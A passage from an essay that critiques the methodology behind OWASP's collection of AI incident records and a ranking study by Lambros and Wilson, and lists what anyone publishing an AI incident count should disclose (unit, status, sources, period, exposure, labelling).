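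Lambros and Wilson conclude that the expert ranking is "robust" because four other classifiers did not improve on the original one, but this does not follow. The experts voted without using a classifier, so replacing it could not change their votes. The test supports a narrower claim about the ranking derived from the records. That ranking correlated closely with the ranking in the hand-checked set (0.918, where 1 is a perfect match), though one person had decided which labels in the set were correct. In a second collection, of 46 incidents involving agents, the classifier reproduced only 26% of the labels that other OWASP members had assigned.

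Lambros and Wilson published most of their data and acknowledged many of these limits themselves, which is why outsiders can check their work for such problems. Few of the vendors' surveys and trackers allow this.

### What to publish with a count

Anyone who publishes a count of AI incidents should state at least the following:

- **The unit.** Does one entry represent a flaw, a news report, an event or a person harmed?
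- **The status of the entries.** How many are confirmed breaches, and how many are allegations, demonstrations or unexploited flaws?
- **The sources and the admission rule.** Where did the entries come from, what did the editors leave out, and did they remove duplicates?
- **The period.** Do the dates refer to the events or to their publication, and did the sources, the rules or any reporting law change along the way?
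- **The exposure.** How much use does the count cover? If nobody knows, the publisher should say so and not claim that the risk has risen or fallen.
- **The labelling.** Who or what assigned the categories, what were the precision and recall on a checked sample, and how wide is the resulting range?

OWASP's collection contains 6,639 public records, about 95% of them from software vulnerability databases. Language models labelled the records, and one person checked 1,200 of them. The models judged 2,394 to be out of scope. The collection does not include a count of confirmed breaches or a measure of exposure.
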